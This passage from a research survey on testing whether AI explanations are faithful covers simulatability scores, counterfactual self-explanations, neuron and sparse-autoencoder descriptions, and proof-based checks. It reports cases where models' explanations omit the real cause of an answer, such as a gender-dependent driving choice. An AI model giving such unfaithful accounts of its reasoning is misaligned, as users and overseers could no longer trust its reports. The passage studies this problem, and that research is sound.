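Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the predictor's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 4. The plain uplift is 17.6 points, but the adjusted score is only 8 because it weights the two groups equally. This only partly corrects for leakage, since an explanation that just repeats the answer still adds to the leaking group's uplift. The most successful of the four methods tested wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. Its adjusted score was almost as high as that of human explanations.

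### Generality and precision

Leakage matters much less if the predictor has to predict the answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to free-text explanations. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. For each explanation, an AI model wrote several related questions, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Chen and colleagues then calculated two scores:

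precision = *implied answers that match the model's* / *questions with an implied answer*

generality = 1 − *average similarity between pairs of those questions*

One similarity measure is the fraction of distinct content words that two questions share. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three such words, so their similarity is 1/3. If these were the only two questions, the generality would be 2/3. An explanation that applies to more varied questions has higher generality, whether or not its implications are correct. In the experiments, the two scores were unrelated.

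People often need their own knowledge to decide what an explanation implies. They know that pigs are omnivores, so from "omnivores can use chopsticks" they may conclude that the model would say pigs can too. If the model doesn't treat pigs as omnivores, it may answer "no", which lowers the explanation's precision even though the answer is consistent with the explanation.

For yes-or-no questions that required general knowledge, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. In one case, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader who relied on the explanation would have wrongly predicted "yes", even if everything it said about Morocco was true.

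Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.02 with precision, compared with about 0.38 between different people's ratings. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more accurate about the model.

As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score can detect explanations that support a different answer from the model's own. But they did not compare these predictions with ones made without explanations, so a precision of 80% is hard to interpret.

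### Testing on unfamiliar values

*ALMANACS*, a set of tests by Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), includes this comparison. It uses questions with no objectively correct answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring, so a predictor can't succeed just by knowing the facts. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. The questions used to make the explanations contain only some of these phrases. The test questions contain new phrases and new combinations, so a predictor can't rely entirely on similar cases.

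Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten similar questions with the target model's answers, then had it predict the target model's answer to a test question. In the main conditions, they also gave it an explanation of each of the ten answers, but never one for the test question, so the explanations could not give away the answer. They compared GPT-4's predicted probability of "yes" with the target model's using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 0.09 for a prediction of 60% when the true probability is 80%.

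Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one target model and 0.08 for the other. With each of four kinds of explanation, including the models' own written reasons and lists of important words, its averages were between 0.08 and 0.10, and no kind reliably helped. Ten people who made predictions for a sample of the questions didn't clearly benefit overall either.

GPT-4 could use explanations if they were good enough. When Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula of their own, a rough description of the formula reduced the score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. The poor results are therefore probably due more to the explanations than to the predictor. But those results come from two small models released in 2023, and a predictor can already learn quite a lot from ten sample answers, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

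### How much of the gap an explanation closes

A much larger experiment with newer models had more encouraging results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, wanted a test that doesn't depend on models falling for planted hints, because they expected this to become rare as models improve. They proposed the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

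If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, which means the predictor makes 30% fewer errors. An increase from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30, although it is only three points, because the predictor had fewer errors to remove. A fall from 70% to 67% gives −0.10. When accuracy without explanations is already very high, the denominator is small, so small chance differences in accuracy can change the gain a lot.

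The researchers used seven datasets, including records of heart disease, diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, plus a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They turned each record into a short description, and the target model gave a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Five AI predictors saw the record and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer for a similar record, once with the explanation and once without. The study used 18 target models and 7,000 pairs of records, 1,000 from each dataset.

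Both records in each pair came from the original data and differed in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which the researchers generated from a template. Using real records avoids impossible inputs, such as a breast cancer patient produced by an earlier method who was in her thirties but had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Pairs this similar can also separate causes that usually go together. For the lender that looks only at postcode, two applicants with the same postcode but different incomes would separate the effect of postcode from that of income.

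Explanations helped predictors for every target model. The table shows a selection, with accuracy averaged over the five predictors.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
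| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, had the highest gain. More reasoning time made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 and helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly. For the Qwen models, predictors did better with the explanation in the final answer than with the private reasoning that came before it, although the reasoning was over five times as long. The reasoning may have included so many features that the important ones were hard to pick out.

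The gain varied much more between topics than between the larger models. It averaged 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas. For some models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. The gain for Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas was −30%.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight ahead, four men die, and if it swerves, four women die. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. The researchers then swapped the men and women. The principle still implies continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Its explanations never mentioned gender.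 Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

This looks like an explanation that hides the real cause, but such cases don't seem typical. On the income records, highly misleading explanations were no more likely than usual when a person's race, sex or age was changed. For breast cancer, they were most likely when the change was to whether the patient had received radiation therapy, at 1.8 times the usual rate. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use features that are relevant to the task. But their evidence is an average, and there are exceptions. In one income prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status, but its answer changed when those features did.

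The label "highly misleading" is also too broad. It requires all five predictors to be wrong with the explanation, but not that any of them would have been right without it. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading. In other cases, the target model may have given an unusual answer by chance.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits how high the gain can go. If a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, a predictor can be right at most 80% of the time. The researchers therefore ran two models repeatedly on the same questions and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always chose the model's most common answer to each question. For Qwen 3 32B, the highest possible gain was 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that its explanations achieved. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of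 the errors that predictors still made with Qwen's explanations, and about a seventh with Gemma's.

The rest may occur even when the explanation is true. An explanation of one diagnosis may correctly name the patient's age as the main reason and leave out chest pain, which made little difference in that case. That explanation doesn't help a predictor with a patient whose chest pain is different.

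### Replacing the explanation with another model's

These gains might occur because any sensible text about heart disease helps a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family of target model | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
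|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

In every family, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behavior more than another model's did. The differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Only 5% to 12% of the gain depended on the target model explaining itself, and another model's explanation provided the rest. The advantage is roughly one extra correct prediction in every 80 to 200.

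In one case where the source of the explanation did matter, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. GPT-5.2 then predicted that a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer, would stay. All five predictors anticipated this answer when given GPT-5.2's own explanation, and none did when given Claude's. When the researchers swapped explanations only between these two models, at different reasoning settings, the advantage of a model's own explanation was larger, at 3.4 to 8.9 points.

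Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. In a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to detect what is influencing its answer, or may have learned general facts about its own behaviour during training. The swap can't distinguish between these possibilities. However, a cross-training test on behaviour from real conversations found no privileged access.

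The other 90% or so of the gain is harder to interpret. Much of it may come from true information. Language models learn from similar texts, so one model's explanation of a diagnosis may be largely correct for another. For example, most models probably treat age as a risk factor for heart disease.

Some of the gain may come from explanations making predictors more inclined to expect the original answer. Without explanations, predictors expected the target model to change its answer too often. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With an explanation, this fell to 18%. Mayne and colleagues describe this as explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. But a text that argues for the original answer could do this even if it gives the wrong reasons, and another model's explanation would have the same effect because it argues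 for the same answer.

Experimenters would again need an equally convincing false explanation to separate this effect from the value of true information. The swap can't separate the two, because nobody knows which of the swapped explanations were true of the target model.

Hong and Roth found a larger advantage for a model's own reasoning when they tried a similar swap with questions about short passages. Step-by-step reasoning from the model Llama 3 8B raised a predictor's accuracy at predicting Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and at predicting two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit transferred. Some passages don't contain the answer, and reasoning that points this out can help predict whether any careful model will decline to answer.

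In the same experiment, short reasons that models wrote after answering raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 18 to 24 for step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found that short reasons helped more, probably because the tasks differed. Reasoning about a passage can reveal what the model found in it, which also helps predict its next answer, while a short explanation of a patient record already lists the features that matter. Making explanations more fluent didn't help. Hong and Roth had an AI model rewrite lists of influential sentences and words in smoother prose, and the rewritten versions raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

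### The choice of questions and predictor

A score of 30% depends on the test questions and the predictor as well as the explanation, and changing either can change the score considerably. Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B on pairs that differed in up to one, three or five features. The gain fell steadily as they allowed more differences, because an explanation of one case has less bearing on a very different case. When they applied the measure to written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the original seven datasets.

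Questions that are too remote from the explanation also test the wrong thing. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model's explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. A follow-up question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, someone needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, and the hummingbird explanation doesn't include that.

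Stronger predictors benefit less. The table gives results for three of the five predictors, with gains calculated from their accuracy.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Dividing by the room for improvement doesn't remove the difference between predictors, though it was meant to make their results comparable. A strong predictor can already guess much of what a weaker one learns from the explanation, so the published averages might be lower with the best models of late 2026 as predictors. The five predictors broadly agreed on which target models had the more useful explanations, so the rankings are more reliable than any particular percentage.

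The measured gain also depends on what predictors see in the comparison condition. In the main experiment, predictors without an explanation still saw the target model's answer to the first record. When Mayne and colleagues withheld that answer too, Qwen 3 0.6B went from having the least useful explanations to having the highest gain in its family. The model gave the same answer to almost every record, so most of that gain came from seeing one answer rather than from the explanation.

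In an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth varied both the questions and the predictor. GPT-4 and two other models answered yes-or-no questions, and predictors guessed the models' answers to altered versions. Some alterations replaced a word, such as "car" with "sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" Others reversed an assumption or added facts. AI models wrote the remaining questions freely.

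Explanations raised a weaker AI predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The accuracy of 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each of seven kinds, a change this small could easily be due to chance. The AI predictors could also decline to guess. If the scoring counted this as an error, part of their improvement may have come from answering more often.

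People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Some wrote down how an explanation had changed their minds. One person read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The researchers give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer. A 15-point gain for an AI predictor is therefore a poor guide to how much the same explanation will help a person.

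Simulatability has also become a training goal, as in Hase and Potts' work on admitting to hints. This makes the choice of questions and predictor even more important, because training will favour explanations that help that predictor with those questions, whether or not they are useful for other predictors or questions.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask a model directly which change to the input would reverse its answer, so that no predictor has to work out what an explanation implies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models. One task was to judge from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. Another was to judge from size, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and a third was to judge whether a patient had heart disease.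 Each dataset contained every possible combination of the values, fewer than 2,000 in all, so the researchers could run the model on every input and find the smallest change that would reverse each answer.

They then gave the model's proposed change back to it in a new conversation. Without further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that worked. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its changes were far larger than necessary. On average, they overshot the nearest successful change by 16% of the full range of the data for income, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. Asked how a cheaper house could exceed $1.5 million, in 46% of cases o3 proposed the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone could have correctly guessed, without knowing anything about o3, that it would judge such a house to be expensive.

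When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most proposals failed. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks and models, only 15% of proposals were the smallest possible change, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. A patient given such an explanation might wrongly conclude that slightly lower blood pressure would have led to a low-risk prediction.

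Answers that change with the task's wording can't explain most of these failures. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed proposals failed under every wording. More capable models and models that reasoned longer did not generally do better.

This is compatible with the gains in the 2026 experiment. A predictor can benefit from learning that a model weighs age heavily, even if the model can't identify the age at which its answer would change. But a loan applicant who wants to know how much more she must earn needs the exact threshold, and this evidence suggests that a language model's own account of it is unreliable.

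Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that size does matter when models edit text. They asked ten models, ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to change a film review or a pair of sentences just enough to reverse their own classification. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the success rate. The models in the 2025 study had at least 27 billion parameters or were large commercial systems, so they may already have been past the range where size helps most.

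The task also depends less on self-knowledge. Any competent writer can turn a positive review into a negative one by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", and most classifiers will then change their answer. Kalyvas and colleagues don't compare a model's edits with those of another model, so we can't tell from the success rate how much of the ability is specific to self-explanation.

They also asked models to identify the reasons for their classification before editing the text. The resulting edits were smaller and more often involved words that people had marked as important, so someone judging the edits by eye would probably have preferred them. But they reversed the classification less often.

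## Testing explanations of a model's internal parts

Besides asking a language model to explain itself, researchers can look inside the network and describe what its parts do. Some of these descriptions are about what a part responds to, for example "this neuron responds to years". A neuron is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for each word or piece of a word that the model reads. Researchers can test such a description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on text that wasn't used to write the description.

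Other descriptions are about what a chain of parts computes. In the Dallas experiment, for example, the description is that the model works out "Texas" and then uses it to find "Austin". Testing such a description requires intervening on the parts, such as by replacing Texas with California, as in that experiment.

A neuron may respond to years without affecting what the model writes about them, just as a bank may record applicants' incomes but ignore them when deciding whether to lend. So a description of the neuron can predict its activations perfectly but still poorly predict what will happen if someone changes the neuron.

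### Predicting when a neuron responds

The first large attempt to automate such descriptions came from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe and score the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text with the neuron's activation marked beside each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
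2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation for each word of some excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001".

| Word | Predicted activation | Real activation |
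|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 0 |
| fell | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 | 10 | 8 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| 2001 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation for this excerpt is 0.63. If the last word were "recovered" instead of "2001", it would be 1, because a difference in scale, here 10 versus 8, doesn't affect correlation. The false half of the description lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the text.

It usually won't, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out with the same example. The score uses ten excerpts, five that contain the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. (The real chance of catching the error is somewhat higher, because the other five excerpts mention 2000 and may go on to mention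 2001.)

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work, gives the total as 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. They took 300 of these at random and looked for errors in both directions. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence, to see whether the neuron responded. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that did activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the description. This gave two measures:

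precision = *fitting words that activate the neuron* / *all fitting words tested*

recall = *activating words that fit the description* / *all activating words tested*

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not have better results (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

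This test is stricter than OpenAI's. It counts any activation above zero, however weak, while OpenAI's score of 0.8 was meant to show that a description covers most of a neuron's strongest activations. A description could be right about the strong activations and still fail here. But a reader who sees "days of the week" would expect the neuron to respond to Thursday. Vague wording is also a problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain "related to", and it isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings.

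### Changing the neurons

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the prompt again with 2000 in place of 2023 and copies the activations of the chosen neurons from that run into the 2023 run. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

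The researchers used tasks such as converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. They chose neurons by the GPT-4 descriptions, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activations followed the relevant words. On most tasks, editing neurons with suitable descriptions changed the answer about as often as editing random ones. Editing neurons with descriptions about numbers changed the answer more often than editing random ones, but far less often than editing neurons chosen by their activations.

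The descriptions may still be right about what neurons respond to. OpenAI had already warned that the descriptions do not cover a neuron's effects on later parts of the network. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and one reason may be that many neurons carry the same information. The effect of one is then hidden, as with the unemployed applicant whose past default would have led to a refusal anyway. Changing neurons in groups partly solves this. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the relevant words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

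### Good scores from random networks

Researchers who thought that single neurons mix unrelated concepts looked for better units to describe. Many of them turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, usually called a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the current text. Most *z* values are zero at any moment. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, so each description and its score must take little work to produce.

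*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced simpler tests than predicting every activation. In one common version, whose formula appears in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), an AI judge reads the description and predicts which held-out passages activate the feature:

score = *passages predicted correctly* / *passages tested*

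The choice of passages also matters. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but the judge will make no mistakes unless some passages contain "stop" in another context.

These scores can also be high for networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the scrambled-network check that some heat maps had failed. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of both the original and the scrambled networks. An AI model described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which words in a passage had activated each feature.

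Trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, and their curves overlapped for the largest model. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where the researchers fed a trained network new random numbers for every word, even when a word was repeated.

The features of the random networks mostly responded to one particular word, such as "small" or "tasks". Random weights scramble the numbers representing a word in the same way every time, so a feature can still detect the word. "This feature responds to the word *tasks*" may therefore be true of a random network, and the high score doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, such as terms for economic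 development, but this didn't happen in the random networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 patterns, some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. This can happen because the wrong parts can still add up to nearly the right total, just as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 both make 7. But the fourth kind recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally common.

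Korznikov and colleagues studied real language models, where nobody knows the right features. They compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which they had fixed some components at random values or kept them close to those values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the layer's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
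| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model's output without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last row, the partly random features controlled the model just as well, so interventions may not settle whether features are real. But the partly random features could still learn quite a lot. In one of the three designs, each feature could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, so a feature that began with no resemblance to a true one could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, on a scale where 1 is identical. The comparison shows that the measures don't distinguish a well-learned dictionary from a much cruder one, and it leaves open whether the well-learned features are real.

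*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses a better measure, which compares features from an image model with concepts that people had marked in the pictures, such as the parts and colours of birds. Scores on this measure dropped sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, while most of the other measures in the comparison did not clearly distinguish these cases. But someone has to mark the concepts first, so a feature gets no credit if people have no label for it.

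### Descriptions that change with the data

A description can also be right about one kind of text and wrong about another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A description based on only one of these datasets would have been clear and convincing but would have failed on the other two.

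To see how common this is, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and in 14% of the randomly chosen sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

The most informative comparison was with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody would expect to mean anything. Both people found a pattern in 82% of the sets from these directions. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible activity, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and look alike. A theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme. Repeating the exercise on a different dataset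 is an easy way to check.

### Simplified models that stop matching

Researchers often simplify a part of a model until they can understand how it works. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original. They trained small language models to choose the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})". The model does this by paying attention to the latest unclosed bracket. The researchers compressed the numbers that control this attention and put them back into the model.

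With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose nesting pattern had occurred in training, so it would have passed an ordinary held-out test. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Someone who studied the simplified version would have concluded that the original had learned less than it had.

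Another simplification erred in the opposite direction and would have made the model look more reliable than it was. It made the model attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. The simplified version matched the original on everything except strings nested more deeply than any in training, on which the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often.

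Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap appeared when they simplified one component that copies words from earlier in the code. For repeated words that the original predicted correctly, the simplified version agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java but as little as 61% on the other languages.

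One likely cause is that compression keeps the patterns of activity that vary most and discards the rest, even if the model needs them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The top two patterns were enough for the network to identify the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until the researchers kept at least four.

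### Two accounts of the same algebra

Two teams studied the same kind of small network, trained on a mathematical task, and came to incompatible conclusions about how it works. Such networks should be the easiest place to find a true mechanism, since people understand the task completely and can list every possible input. Here, the network receives two rearrangements of five items and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

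Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers that can stand for rearrangements. It looks up the matrices for the inputs *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores every possible answer *c* by

score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

Here ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* has the same effect as *a* and *b* combined, because the inverse matrix ρ(*c*)⁻¹ then cancels that effect. For example, on a clock, nine hours is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The score is twice the cosine of the angle left after turning back by *c* hours, so it is 2 when *c* is two and 1.73 when *c* is one or three.

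The evidence looked strong because two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the other 15.2% did not worsen the network's performance. Removing the product of the main matrices from the network's activity raised its error measure from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 the network would get by treating all 120 answers as equally likely.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found a different algorithm. In their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into groups called cosets, for example all those that move an item from position 5 to position 1. Suppose the rearrangement that comes first moves an item from position 5 to position *k*, and the next one moves whatever is in position *m* to position 1. Together they move the item from 5 to 1 only if *k* equals *m*.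 One neuron in their account assigns these numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for *k* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for *m* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron adds the number for *k* to the number for *m*, and the sum is zero exactly when *k* equals *m*. If the sum is positive, the neuron activates, which rules out every answer that moves the item from 5 to 1. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. With enough of these neurons to cover all 25 pairs of positions, only one possible answer remains.

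Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions, so both teams had causal evidence. They write that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident in the conclusions.

### Judging between them with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of points that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For rearrangements of four items, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five items they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The value a neuron receives from one input depends on where that input sends a particular corner, so with five corners there are at most five possible values. This explains why one team saw matrices and the other saw neurons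 with a few fixed levels. Wu and colleagues conclude that neither earlier account fully explains what the network does.

To compare the three accounts, they didn't ask which one sounded best or count correct predictions on a sample. They tried to turn each explanation into a proof that the network answers at least a certain share of the 14,400 questions correctly. A computer program, the verifier, receives the network's weights and the explanation and works as follows:

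1. It builds an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation says.
2. For each question, it calculates by how much the idealised network scores the right answer above its closest rival.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the questions for which this difference is too small to change the answer.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and no score in the real network is off by more than 2. The right answer can lose at most 2 points and a rival can gain at most 2, so the right answer still leads by at least 1 and the real network must choose it. If the scores could be off by 3, a rival could overtake the right answer, so the verifier could not count that question.

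A false explanation can't inflate the guaranteed accuracy, because the verifier checks everything against the real weights. It leads to an idealised network that is too far from the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy drops towards zero. A good explanation should also save work. Running all 14,400 questions gives the network's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. But if the explanation by Wu and colleagues is right, the correct answer leads by the same amount on every question, so the verifier can calculate the lead once.

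Their explanation produced a proof three times faster than running every question, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their account is more complete, at least for those 45%. It is weaker evidence against the earlier explanations, because a failed attempt at a proof may mean that the explanation is false or incomplete, or only that nobody has found the right way to use it. The same doubt applies to the other 55% of networks, for which their own explanation gave a weaker guarantee.

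### Fit to data seen and unseen

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the algebra dispute to argue that the field needs explicit criteria for choosing between explanations. In *An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they take several from the philosophy of science, and two of them correspond to the difference between explaining old observations and predicting new ones. For an explanation *E*,

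accuracy = P(*x*_T | *E*)

fruitfulness = P(*x*_I | *E*)

Here *x*_T stands for the data available when someone made the explanation, and *x*_I for data that became available only afterwards. Each formula gives the probability of the data if the explanation is true. ("Accuracy" here means fit to data already seen, which differs from the other uses of the word in explainable AI.)

An invented example shows how the two can disagree. There are ten yes-or-no observations of each kind, and the predictions are independent.

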